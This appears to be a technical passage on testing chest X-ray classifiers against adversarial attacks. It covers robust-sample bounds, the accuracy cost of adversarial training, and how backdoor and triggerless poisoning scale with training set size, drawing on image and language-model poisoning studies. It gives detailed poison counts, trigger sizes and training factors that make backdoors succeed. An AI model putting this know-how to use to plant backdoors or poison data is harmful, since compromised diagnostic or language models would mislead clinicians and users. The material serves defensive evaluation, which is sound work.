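c₁ · ε²√d / log d ≤ n_robust ≤ c₂ · ε²√d

The constants c₁ and c₂ don't depend on d or ε, and the upper limit applies when ε is between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. Above the upper limit, averaging the examples gives a classifier with at most 1% robust error. Below the lower limit, every learning method, including neural networks, has a robust error of nearly 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

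The √d follows from the approximation used earlier for white-box attacks, ε > m / S. A classifier that averages n examples gives a typical test example a margin m of about d. Its weights contain noise of about σ/√n per feature, so when n is small the sum of their absolute values, S, is roughly d · σ/√n. The ratio m / S is then √n / σ, and the attack fails only if n is greater than about ε²σ², which is of the order of ε²√d because σ² is of the order of √d. Random noise cancels across the features, but an attacker can push every feature in the harmful direction, so small errors in the weights add up.

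If d grows with image resolution, going from 256 × 256 to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels multiplies the upper limit by four. But a team can't use the model to work out how many X-rays it needs, because the constants are unknown, ε is measured relative to the size of the class signal rather than in grey levels, and neighbouring pixels in an X-ray are far from independent.

The type of data also matters. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every feature is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many examples to resist attack, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 needs only one, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. Schmidt and colleagues also tried a similar thresholding step on real images. It greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robustness on MNIST, whose images are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on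 CIFAR-10. A defence can therefore work well on a small, simple collection and fail to help on another. X-rays are probably more like CIFAR-10, because they have many shades of grey that matter.

The experiments with nested subsets agreed with the general result. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers, with more than 600,000 training images), reaching a given level of robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same level of clean accuracy. SVHN was large enough for the curves to level off, and clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy.

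Robust accuracy could still be rising after clean accuracy has levelled off, and perhaps faster for one defence than for another. A team that increases its subset only until clean accuracy stops rising, at 20,000 X-rays for example, might therefore wrongly decide that more data would change little. The team needs to plot robust accuracy separately for each defence.

### The accuracy cost

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on unaltered images. In a typical example from *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019), it raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. A hospital would notice a loss of 8 points in daily use, even if no one attacked the system. A team developing a model on 2,000 images therefore wants to know whether the loss will grow or shrink on 100,000, and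 published results conflict.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, clearly on MNIST and less so on CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. They suggest that the attacked images then act like data augmentation, helping the model ignore changes that don't matter. With more training images, the improvement shrank and then adversarial training reduced clean accuracy.

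Raghunathan and colleagues trained on between 1,250 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, with ε from 1/255 to 4/255, and found that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy less as the training set grew. On MNIST, they found no reduction at any training set size. They attribute the loss of accuracy that Tsipras and colleagues reported on MNIST to training that had not converged, and say that different starting weights removed the loss.

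The two sets of CIFAR-10 results are easier to reconcile. Raghunathan and colleagues mention that with about 100 images, adversarial training could be slightly more accurate than normal training. The accuracy gap in favour of normal training may therefore be absent on tiny sets, appear as the set grows, and shrink again later. They expect the gap to disappear with enough data, but that is an extrapolation, since it was still 8 points with all 50,000 images.

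The theoretical models give different results because they are based on different assumptions about what an attack can destroy. Tsipras and colleagues assume one strong feature that gives the right class 95% of the time and many weak features that are almost useless alone but together more than 99% accurate. With 10,000 weak features, each could average only 0.03 in the direction of the correct class. An attack that moves every feature by 0.06 can then reverse the weak features' averages, while the strong feature, which is +1 or −1, hardly changes. A robust classifier therefore has to rely on the strong feature, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

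In this model, any classifier with a clean error of δ provably has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A clean accuracy of 99% therefore limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%. More data can't remove this trade-off, because no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust in this setting.

Raghunathan and colleagues assume that such a classifier does exist but is hard to learn. In their example, the correct answer is a staircase, and nearly all the training points lie in the middle of a step. A straight line through those points is simple and fairly accurate, and normal training finds it from a few examples. Adversarial training also requires the answer to stay the same a little to either side of each point, so it has to fit steps. With 40 examples, it has to fit some steps without any data and does badly. With 25,000, every step has data, and it becomes more accurate than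 normal training. If the true answer is a flat line, adversarial training is better even with few examples, because the robust answer is also the simple one.

In Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, the outcome depends on the strength of the attack. Their main model again has two classes with opposite averages. Let μ be the average size of each feature and σ its noise. If ε is greater than μ, the attack can cancel the signal. More data leads normal training to rely on the feature more and adversarial training to rely on it less, so the cost keeps growing towards a finite limit. If ε is less than μ, the cost grows at first and later shrinks to zero. It is certain to grow for as long as

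n < max( 3/2, 2 · ln( 1 / (1 − ε/μ) ) ) · (σ/μ)²

With noise ten times the signal, the performance penalty grows with training set size up to at least 150 examples when ε is half of μ, and up to at least about 920 when ε is 99% of μ. A stronger attack can therefore greatly extend the range in which more data makes the penalty worse. The model measures the penalty by a linear loss, not by the share of wrong answers, so these figures don't translate directly into accuracy.

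| Assumption | Accuracy cost as the training set grows |
|---|---|
| The attack can reverse features that the most accurate classifier needs | Remains even with unlimited data |
| An accurate and robust classifier exists but is complicated | Shrinks, then becomes a benefit |
| The robust classifier is also the simplest one | No cost; the benefit shrinks |
| Every feature's signal is stronger than the attack | Grows, then shrinks to zero |
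| Every feature's signal is weaker than the attack | Grows towards a limit |

Which view is right for X-rays depends on how much of the model's accuracy comes from patterns weaker than ε. A change of one or two grey levels wouldn't alter a radiologist's reading, which suggests that a robust classifier could match a radiologist's accuracy. But Tsipras and colleagues point out that some models may outperform people by using faint patterns that people ignore. A classifier that detects a disease from texture too faint for a radiologist to see could lose that ability under adversarial training, and more X-rays wouldn't restore it.

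Unlabelled images may reduce the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training without the expense of more labels. In robust self-training, a normally trained model labels extra images, and a second model then trains adversarially on both these and the original images. Raghunathan and colleagues cite CIFAR-10 results in which this method reached 89.7% clean and 62.5% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for ordinary adversarial training. The two methods used somewhat different training objectives, so the extra data may not account for the whole improvement. The method is attractive for hospitals because they often have many more images than labels, but the first model's mistakes become training labels for the second.

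### Defences tested on medical images

Rodriguez and colleagues trained networks on 5,863 chest X-rays, about 17,800 skin images and 84,495 retinal scans (optical coherence tomography, or OCT). Among the undefended networks, the smallest, with five layers, was the most robust to PGD on all three collections. At one perturbation bound on the X-rays, it was still 88% accurate, while ResNet-50's accuracy fell below 1%. They then adversarially trained four ResNets of different depths, but not the five-layer network. Each cell below gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD.

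| Collection | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 94% / 82% | 88% / 74% | 85% / 73% | 90% / 61% |
| Skin images | 88% / 82% | 90% / 74% | 88% / 80% | 90% / 75% |
| Retinal scans | 78% / 47% | 71% / 63% | 63% / 57% | 89% / 68% |

Adversarial training made the networks much more robust on all three collections, which fits the other evidence that it helps against PGD. Before adversarial training, ResNet-8 was the most robust of the four networks on every collection. Afterwards it was still the most robust on X-rays and skin images, but on retinal scans it was the least robust and ResNet-50 was the most robust.

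The study can't show whether large networks need large training sets to benefit from the defence, because Rodriguez and colleagues didn't vary the training set size within a collection. The retinal collection is by far the largest, but its task also had four classes instead of two, and its training bound was 10/255, compared with 3/255 for X-rays and 1/255 for skin images. The researchers report the spread over ten runs for the undefended networks but not for the defended ones, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

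The accuracy cost has the same problem. On X-rays it ranged from about 3 points for ResNet-8 to 12 for ResNet-32. On retinal scans it ranged from about 7 points for ResNet-50 to 32 for ResNet-32. The larger collection had the larger costs for three of the four networks, but the larger training bound could easily explain that. (The retinal costs are also less certain, because the paper prints the same four clean accuracies for the undefended ResNets on skin images and retinal scans, which may be a copying error.)

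In *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2022) examined cancer images from CT, mammography and MRI. Adversarial training made the models more accurate on attacked images, but helped less against stronger attacks. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites results in which an attack with ε = 0.004, about one grey level, reduced accuracy to 25.6% on CT, 23.9% on mammography and 6.4% on MRI. It adds that adversarial training rarely restores the original performance. Comparing scan types doesn't isolate the effect of training set size, because the diseases and the difficulty of the tasks also differ.

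Adversarial training doesn't have to reduce accuracy on medical images. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* reports no significant difference in AUC between normally and adversarially trained models when the training sets were large and the networks used dual batch normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal values using averages over each batch of images, and the dual version keeps separate averages for clean and attacked images. The study attributes the accuracy losses other groups found mainly to using one set of averages for both.

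If that is right, a team that tries adversarial training on 2,000 X-rays with ordinary batch normalisation could see a large drop in accuracy and wrongly blame the small training set. Training with both versions of batch normalisation on 2,000 images and on 100,000 would show how much of the drop comes from training set size and how much from normalisation. The full-set runs take a lot of compute, but the team can first compare the two versions on the subset. A large difference there would show that the shared averages are part of the problem.

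## Testing backdoor poisoning: a fixed number or a fixed share of images

Unlike an evasion test, a backdoor test requires the team to choose how many training images to poison. When the training set grows from 2,000 X-rays to 100,000, the team can keep either the number of poisoned images or their share the same, and the choice can reverse the result. Experiments on captioned photographs and language models suggest that the number matters much more than the share, at least when clean training data never contain the trigger. The medical evidence is more limited than one recent article implies.

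### What each budget would show

Suppose about 200 poisoned images are enough to install a backdoor at any training set size. The team poisons 20 of its 2,000 images (1%), the backdoor fails, and the team concludes that its models withstand 1% poisoning. But 1% of the full 100,000-image training set is 1,000 images, five times as many as the attack needs, so the backdoor works in the final model.

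If the attack instead needs 1% of the training images to be poisoned, testing with a fixed number is misleading. Two hundred poisoned images are 10% of the small set, which is enough for the backdoor to work, but only 0.2% of the full set, which is too few.

| Poison budget | On 2,000 images | On 100,000 images | If about 200 images suffice at any size | If the attack needs 1% at any size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
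| 1% of the images | 20 images | 1,000 images | Fails on the subset, works on the full set | Works on both |
| 200 images | 10% | 0.2% | Works on both | Works on the subset, fails on the full set |

Researchers usually choose what share of the training images to poison, rather than how many. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a standard set of tests for backdoor attacks and defences on images, compares 12 attacks and 16 defences at five poison shares on four datasets. Using the same share works well for comparing attacks on the same training set. But if two of the datasets differ tenfold in size, the same share means ten times as many poisoned images in the larger one.

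The right budget also depends on who the attacker is. A technician who slips in a few images a day can poison a roughly fixed number, regardless of how many other images the hospital has. A compromised hospital that supplies one fiftieth of a shared collection could poison up to 2% of it, however large it grows. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a case between the two, in which one of 50 institutions contributes 20,000 images, 250 of them poisoned. That is 1.25% of the institution's images but 0.025% of the whole collection.

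Even if the number of poisoned images decides whether the backdoor works, their share affects how easily someone notices it. A reviewer who checks 100 random training images is almost certain to find at least one of 200 poisoned images in a set of 2,000, but has only about an 18% chance in a set of 100,000. A large share can also lower accuracy on clean images. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early study of backdoors, found that errors on clean handwritten digits increased with the poison share. A test with 200 poisoned images in the small set may therefore correctly predict that the backdoor will work on the full set, but greatly overstate how easy it would be to catch.

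### From 50,000 to 3 million photographs

The clearest image evidence comes from *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), in which Carlini and Terzis trained models on photographs and captions from the web. In contrastive learning, one network turns each image into a list of numbers, another does the same for each caption, and training makes the lists for matching pairs more alike. The model can then classify a photograph by comparing it with descriptions such as "a photo of a cat", so the training images don't need labels.

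The trigger was a patch covering about 0.5% of the image. With 300 poisoned examples among 3 million, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time. Measuring the success rate directly at three different shares of poisoned examples took about 10,000 hours of GPU time, so Carlini and Terzis studied training set size with a score that needed less computing time. The score measures how much more similar the model's internal representations of two images become when both images carry the trigger. Similarity rose from about 0.1 for two ordinary photographs to 0.78 for two with the trigger, an increase of about five standard deviations.

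They then cut the training set to as few as 50,000 examples, keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed, and trained eight models for each setting.

| Training examples | 75 poisoned: share | 75 poisoned: strength | 300 poisoned: share | 300 poisoned: strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.15% | Full | 0.6% | Full |
| 1 million | 0.0075% | Full | 0.03% | Full |
| 2 million | 0.0038% | Weaker | 0.015% | Full |
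| 3 million | 0.0025% | Weaker | 0.01% | Full |

With 300 poisoned examples, the backdoor stayed equally strong while their share of the training set fell 60-fold. With 75, it weakened only once the training set exceeded a million examples. Carlini and Terzis suggest that there is a threshold number of poisoned examples, above which adding clean ones makes little difference.

The threshold could itself be a very small share. In these experiments, every combination with a share of at least 0.0075% worked fully, and every combination below 0.004% was weaker. To dilute 300 poisoned examples as much as 75 among 2 million, Carlini and Terzis would have needed 8 million training examples, more than the dataset contained. One rule that fits all the results is that the attack needs

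k ≥ max( k₀, s₀ · n )

where k is the poison count, n is the training set size, k₀ is a minimum count and s₀ is a minimum share. The results put s₀ somewhere between 0.004% and 0.0075%. For the team's 100,000 X-rays, that would be between four and eight images, so the minimum count would probably decide the outcome. But Carlini and Terzis didn't vary training set size with fewer than 75 poisoned examples, so k₀ could be anything up to 75.

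These numbers shouldn't be used as limits for an X-ray classifier. In ordinary supervised training, an attacker can attach the wrong label directly, while in contrastive learning the attacker can only use an image's caption to influence how the model represents the image. The similarity score also measures attack success only indirectly. The chance that the model gives two images the same label rises steeply with their similarity, so a moderate fall in the score could mean a large fall in attack success. The experiment does show that a large fall in the poisoned share need not weaken a backdoor.

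### Why clean images may not help

A simplified classifier shows why dilution can fail. Suppose it has one weight, w, that has an effect only when the trigger is present. Training on one image in a batch of B images changes this weight by

Δw = (η / B) · (1 − p) · t

Here η is the learning rate, and p is the probability the model already gives to the attacker's label. t is 1 if the image carries the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. A clean image can teach the model a lot about pneumonia, but it doesn't change the trigger's weight because t = 0.

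Over E epochs, k poisoned images can raise the weight by at most

η · E · k / B

This limit does not depend on the size of the training set. With a larger set, each batch contains fewer poisoned images on average, but each epoch has more batches, so the two effects cancel. With 20 epochs and 200 poisoned images, the model trains on poisoned images 4,000 times whether the set contains 2,000 images or 100,000.

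This assumes the team trains both models for the same number of epochs. If it uses the same number of updates T instead, the limit becomes η · T · k / n, and the outcome depends on the share k / n. With 1,260 updates and batches of 32, the subset model trains on poisoned images about 4,000 times, but the full-set model does so only about 80 times. The team could wrongly conclude that more clean data had protected the full-set model, when it had trained that model too briefly to learn the trigger.

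Gu and colleagues found parts of real networks that behave somewhat like the separate weight in this example. In a network trained on poisoned images of digits, some first-layer filters appeared to respond specifically to the trigger. In a network for US traffic signs, they found no such filters, but some groups of neurons in a later layer were active only when the trigger was present. But most weights in a real network are shared, so training on clean images can still disturb what the network has learned about the trigger.

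The argument fails if clean images contain something like the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a small bright mark that also appears in 0.1% of clean X-rays. The subset then has about two correctly labeled clean images with the mark, and the full set has about 100. Fifty poisoned images would outnumber the two but not the 100, so the share of poisoned images would matter. Gu and colleagues avoided this problem in the digit experiment by checking that the corner where they put the trigger was always dark in clean images. A medical team should check its clean images too, because X-rays often contain side markers, text and metal objects.

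A triggered image still contains evidence for its true label, which the backdoor has to outweigh. If the model trained on the full set classifies clean images by wider margins, the backdoor may need a somewhat larger trigger weight, and therefore more poisoned images. The required number of poisoned images could then rise slowly with training set size, even if no clean image contains the trigger.

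### Evidence from language models

The largest experiments on this question used text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Their backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model at its standard training length, and 0.00016% for the largest model.

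The largest models had more parameters as well as more training text. Larger language models tend to learn from fewer examples, so their size could have hidden some of the effect of diluting the poisoned examples with clean text. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and double the standard amount of text, and the attack was about equally effective. This is better evidence that the attack depends on a fixed number of poisoned examples, but it covers only a fourfold range of data for each model.

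Their fine-tuning experiments kept the model fixed and varied the amount of training data much more, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, which is close to the range that concerns the X-ray team. One backdoor made GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model from OpenAI, answer in German instead of English. At all three training set sizes, the attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest.

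For another model, Llama 3.1 8B, Souly and colleagues fitted an equation to attack success:

attack success ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k)

According to this equation, going from 2,000 training examples to 100,000 would require only about three more poisoned examples for the same attack success. The equation is a convenient summary and shouldn't be used to predict a particular result. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data could lead to a different one. Their similar equation for GPT-3.5 Turbo, as printed, puts 80% success at about 32 poisoned examples for the smallest set, although the experiments needed at least 50. (Rounded coefficients may explain the difference.)

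Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) also found in *SilentCall*, across 161 fine-tuning runs, that the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training set, predicted whether a backdoor took hold. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed.

The counts themselves are unlikely to carry over from text to X-rays. Among other differences, Souly and colleagues mostly trained large models with a single pass through the data, while a medical team usually trains a much smaller network for many epochs. But the explanation for the constant count is not specific to text. The trigger phrase is almost absent from clean documents, and an artificial patch is almost absent from clean photographs, so in both cases training on clean data does little to remove the backdoor.

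### A backdoor in chest X-rays

In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) tested backdoors on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of about 112,000 X-rays. The trigger was a black square, from 1 × 1 to 4 × 4 pixels, and the attacker wanted the model to report a chosen disease whenever the square was present. They trained a DenseNet-121 four times with different random seeds.

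An attack counted as successful if the model gave the chosen disease a probability of at least 0.6 on a triggered image from a patient who didn't have it. Attack success reached about 100% for every trigger size. Performance on clean images changed little. With a 3 × 3 trigger, the AUC was 0.851, compared with 0.846 for a model trained without poisoned images.

Nwadike and colleagues show that a backdoor can work in a realistic chest X-ray classifier, but not how many poisoned images it needs. They put the trigger on 40% of the training images, probably tens of thousands, and used only one training set size. On the team's subset, 40% would be 800 images. If 200 poisoned images were enough, the attack would work easily at both sizes, so repeating the study on the subset would not show whether the number or the share of poisoned images mattered.

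The study also shows why a backdoor test needs an unpoisoned model for comparison. By the same definition, the attack "succeeded" on 57% of triggered images in the model trained without the trigger, with a standard deviation of 27 points across seeds. These successes were false alarms for the chosen disease. At a probability cutoff of 0.9, the figure was still 27%.

Ordinary misclassifications could easily distort a comparison between training set sizes, because a weak model trained on a small set may make more of them. Suppose the attacker's label is "normal" and, without any poison, the subset model calls 30% of pneumonia X-rays normal and the full-set model calls 10% normal. If the backdoor fails and adds nothing to either figure, measured attack success still falls from 30% to 10% with more data. The team should train an unpoisoned model at each size, run the same triggered images through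 it, and report its results alongside the poisoned model's.

Attack success also depends on the training epoch. The high success rates reported by Nwadike and colleagues are the best values from any epoch. For a 3 × 3 trigger in a fixed position, with a cutoff of 0.9, attack success was 99.8% in the best epoch but averaged 67% in the worst, with a standard deviation of 24 points across the four seeds. A hospital deploys the model from one epoch, so the team should choose that epoch by its usual rule for clean images and measure attack success there.

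### The claim that 200 to 400 images are enough

Abtahi and colleagues are much more specific about medical imaging. They write that backdooring a convolutional network (the usual type of image classifier) takes about 200 to 400 poisoned samples, whether the network trains on 10,000 images or 1 million. If this were an experimental result for medical images, it would almost settle the question for the X-ray team.

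But Abtahi and colleagues ran no attacks of their own, and for this claim they cite only a 2019 journal version of *BadNets*. The 2017 version used handwritten digits and traffic signs, with no medical images. It varied the share of poisoned digits but not the size of the training set. The digit set, MNIST, had 60,000 images and the traffic sign set had 8,612, both far below a million.

The number of poisoned images doesn't match either. Gu and colleagues report that the digit attack worked even when poisoned images were only 10% of the training set, which is at least 6,000 images. A smaller number might also have worked, but this result doesn't support a threshold of 200 to 400, or the claim that the threshold stays the same when the training set grows a hundredfold.

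Abtahi and colleagues expect the number of poisoned samples needed to stay constant because, they say, 250 of them give the model 750 to 1,250 exposures to the backdoor over three to five epochs, regardless of how much clean data it has. The simplified classifier above leads to a similar conclusion, and experiments by Souly and colleagues support it for text. For images, the contrastive-learning experiments would have been a better source than *BadNets*. Abtahi and colleagues cite those experiments for a different point, about backdoors that survive fine-tuning.

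They also cite *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) to argue that percentage budgets are flawed. More broadly, that paper's main finding was that both backdoor attacks and other kinds of poisoning were highly sensitive to the test setup, and that existing methods might not work in realistic conditions. This is a reason to be cautious about applying any single poisoning budget to all medical networks, including a fixed number of images.

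The claim of a roughly constant count may still be right for medical images, and the team can test it without using the full set. It could first find two poison counts on the subset, one that usually fails and one that usually works. Suppose these are 20 and 100. It would then try both counts in a set of 10,000:

| Training images | 20 poisoned images | 100 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1%: usually fails | 5%: usually works |
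| 10,000 | 0.2%: should fail under either rule | 1%: works if the count matters, fails if the share matters |

The bottom-right result distinguishes between the two explanations. With five seeds for each combination, the team would train 20 models, which at equal epochs takes about 1.2 times as much computation as training one model on all 100,000 images. If attack success varies widely between seeds, the team should report how many of the five runs succeeded, because an average of 50% could mean that the backdoor worked perfectly in some models and hardly at all in others.

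### What could change the count

Even if the number of poisoned images matters more than their share of the training set, the number needed varies with the trigger, the network and the training. A development test often differs from the final model in at least one of these.

Carlini and Terzis poisoned 75 of 3 million examples. A 2 × 2 pixel trigger failed, a 4 × 4 trigger began to work, and a 16 × 16 trigger worked better, with no clear further gain from larger ones. If the team shrinks its images to save computation in quick experiments, a backdoor could fail in the development test but work at full resolution. For example, a 4 × 4 mark on a 1,024 × 1,024 X-ray becomes a single pixel at 256 × 256.

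The most dangerous trigger can also change with the number of poisoned examples. With 75, a trigger in a fixed position was partly effective, while one in random positions had almost no effect. Above about 300, the trigger in random positions was more effective. A test that poisons 1% of a small subset could therefore rank triggers incorrectly for the full set, where 1% is many more images.

Network size also made a large difference. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes learned it well and sometimes hardly at all, and models with 30 million learned it every time. A team that uses a small network for its subset experiments and a larger one for the final model may find the small network safe and wrongly credit the training data or a defence.

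Training length and learning rate affect how much the model learns from each poisoned image. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 examples, they needed 90 poisoned examples for 80% success at the lowest learning rate but only 20 at a rate 16 times higher. The simplified classifier correctly predicts the direction of this effect, but it predicts a 16-fold difference instead of the observed 4.5-fold one. If the team lowers the learning rate when it moves to the full set, it may need more poisoned images for the same backdoor, even though the extra clean images have not weakened it.

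The way poisoned examples are spread across batches may also matter. Souly and colleagues found that the model needed more poisoned examples in total to learn the backdoor when many of them appeared in the same batch. They suspect the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. With 200 poisoned X-rays and batches of 32, nearly all of the subset's 63 updates per epoch include a poisoned image. On the full set, the same 200 images are spread over about 194 updates per epoch. If this also applies to image classifiers, 200 poisoned images could be more effective in the larger set, and the subset test would underestimate the danger.

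The amount of clean data can matter much more when the model trains on it after the poisoned data. In one fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples first, and attack success fell to nearly zero after about 100,000 clean examples. A hospital could face a similar situation if it downloads a pre-trained model that contains a backdoor and fine-tunes it on its own clean X-rays. The backdoor might survive fine-tuning on 2,000 images but not on 100,000.

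This is less likely if the hospital trains only the last layers. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for US traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The new network was 74.9% accurate on clean signs but 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger, and the neurons that had responded to the trigger still responded to it. Training on more Swedish signs could have changed how the final layers used those neurons, but not the neurons themselves.

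Augmentation could raise or lower the number of poisoned images needed to plant a backdoor. Random cropping often removes a mark at the edge of an X-ray but leaves one in the centre, so a team that adds a corner mark to 200 images may train on far fewer visible triggers than it thinks. If the mark stays in the picture, shifting or rotating it could teach the model to recognize it in more positions. The team should check how often the trigger is still visible after augmentation.

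## Testing poisoning without a trigger

Triggerless poisoning has to change how a model labels ordinary images, and a clean training set usually contains many similar images. More clean data should therefore weaken triggerless poisoning more than it weakens a backdoor. Experiments on everyday photographs partly support this, but they also show that the attack that does the most damage with a small training set can do less damage than another attack with a large one.

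Attacks on one chosen image, such as the attacker's own next X-ray, need different tests from attacks on overall accuracy or on accuracy for one disease. An attack on a single image either works or fails in each trained model, so estimating its success rate requires training many models. Testers can measure an attack on overall accuracy across the whole test set after training one model. Hospitals can also notice this kind of attack more easily, because routine accuracy checks would reveal it.

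### Why clean images compete with the poison

Suppose a classifier labels an X-ray by a majority vote among the training images that most resemble it. If a share q of the N clean training images resemble the attacker's target and have the correct label, the attacker needs k poisoned images near the target, where

k > q · N

With q = 0.5%, the attacker needs more than 10 poisoned images in a training set of 2,000 and more than 500 in a set of 100,000, so the attack depends on the share of images that are poisoned rather than on their number alone. For a backdoor, q is close to zero because clean images don't carry the trigger.

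An unusual X-ray has fewer similar clean images to offset the poisoned ones. If only 0.01% of images resemble it, the full set has about 10 of them, and roughly four out of five random subsets of 2,000 have none. A neural network can also learn an exception for a few images instead of following the majority of similar ones. An attacker may be able to make poisoned images that the network treats as closer to the target than any clean image.

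Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, studied how many training labels an attacker must change before a linear classifier can give one test item the wrong label. In one case, changing two of about 1,400 labels was enough that a classifier could label a handwritten 0 as a 4. The attacks they found changed an average of 1,758 labels on 6,920 film-review sentences, but 1,390 on the larger set of 10,800 clothing images. In both cases, retraining on the changed labels gave the attacker's result about 98% to 99% of the time. These label counts are upper limits, since a better search might find attacks that change fewer labels, but they suggest that the task matters as well as the amount of data.

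### Fine-tuning and training from scratch

If a team fine-tunes only the last layer of a pre-trained network, an attacker who knows that network can work out how it will represent the target and prepare poisoned images with similar features. When a network trains from scratch, its features keep changing, so the poisoned images' features may not stay close to the target's.

Schwarzschild and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10 experiments that either fine-tuned the last layer on 2,500 images or trained from scratch on all 50,000. The bullseye polytope attack succeeded in 85% of the fine-tuning trials but only 2.3% of the trials from scratch. The Witches' Brew attack still succeeded in 26% of the trials from scratch, so training from scratch is not a reliable defence.

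The X-ray team should therefore avoid testing a fine-tuned model on the subset and then training the final model from scratch. If the final model will also be fine-tuned on 2,000 images, the small set is the actual training set, so the team doesn't need to extrapolate the result to a larger one.

### Two attacks that change places

Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied the training set size while keeping the poison share at 1%. They compared two attacks that each target a single image. Feature collision gives each poisoned image features close to the target's. Convex polytope alters the poisoned images so that a mixture of their features matches the target's. The table gives success rates with one standard error.

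| Training images | Poisoned images | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 46% ± 7 | 100% ± 7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 47% ± 7 | 100% ± 7 |
| 2,500 | 25 | 67% ± 7 | 98% ± 7 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 63% ± 7 | 88% ± 5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 72% ± 6 | 82% ± 5 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 76% ± 6 | 76% ± 6 |
| 30,000 | 300 | 72% ± 6 | 55% ± 7 |
| 40,000 | 400 | 80% ± 6 | 43% ± 7 |
| 50,000 | 500 | 78% ± 6 | 26% ± 6 |

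(The error of 7 points beside 100% is deliberately cautious, because the usual formula would give zero.)

Convex polytope is the stronger attack by 31 points on 2,500 images, but feature collision is stronger by 52 points on 50,000. Both gaps are more than three times their standard error, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less certain which attack is stronger between 10,000 and 30,000 images. A team that chose its defence based on the subset results could end up protecting the final model against the weaker attack.

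The backdoor attacks in the same experiment followed different patterns. The clean-label backdoor succeeded in at most 10% of trials on sets of up to 20,000 images, 30% on 30,000 and 92% on 50,000. A threshold of a few hundred poisoned images would produce a similar curve.

The crossing could also come from differences in setup, because each attack ran in a version of its original one. Feature collision was tested with all layers of a small AlexNet open to fine-tuning, and convex polytope with only the last layer of a ResNet-18. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the same pre-trained network and training method for both attacks. The order reversed again, though the gaps were smaller and less certain. Convex polytope led on 500 images, by 19% to 2%, and feature collision led on 50,000, by 18% to 4%.

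### The same number of poisoned images in a larger set

Schwarzschild and colleagues also tried larger poison counts in this common setup while keeping the training set at 2,500 images. Together, the two experiments show the effect of enlarging the training set while the poison count stays the same.

| Poisoned images | Training images | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,500 | 23% | 24% |
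| 50 | 5,000 | 10% | 19% |
| 100 | 2,500 | 59% | 38% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 23% | 19% |
| 250 | 2,500 | 93% | 49% |
| 250 | 25,000 | 14% | 2% |

The attack success rate fell in all six comparisons, although the drop from 24% to 19% could easily be chance. The comparison with 250 poisoned images is extreme, because the smaller set has only 250 images per class and all the poisoned images come from one class. Even so, the results fit the idea that clean images counteract the poisoned ones. Testing a fixed number of poisoned images on a small set would have overstated the danger on larger sets.

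When the poisoned share was held at 1% and the training set grew from 2,500 to 50,000 images, feature collision's success rate changed little, from 22% to 18%, while convex polytope's fell from 33% to 4%. Neither budget therefore predicts the results of both attacks.

### How much the setup matters

In their original setups, feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials and convex polytope in 88%. When Schwarzschild and colleagues added data augmentation, rescaled the pixel values and changed the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights), success fell to 51% for feature collision and 19% for convex polytope, though their appendix gives the latter as 12%. With the original optimizer, the same augmentation and rescaling lowered success to 42% and 37%, so the optimizer affects the size of the gap between the attacks.

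Other changes had even larger effects. Feature collision fell to 4% when the target network was a ResNet-18. Flipping the target image from left to right reduced feature collision to 7% and convex polytope to 40%. An attacker who wants a future X-ray misread cannot know in advance exactly how the patient will stand, so a test that uses the exact target image gives the attacker information that may not be available in practice.

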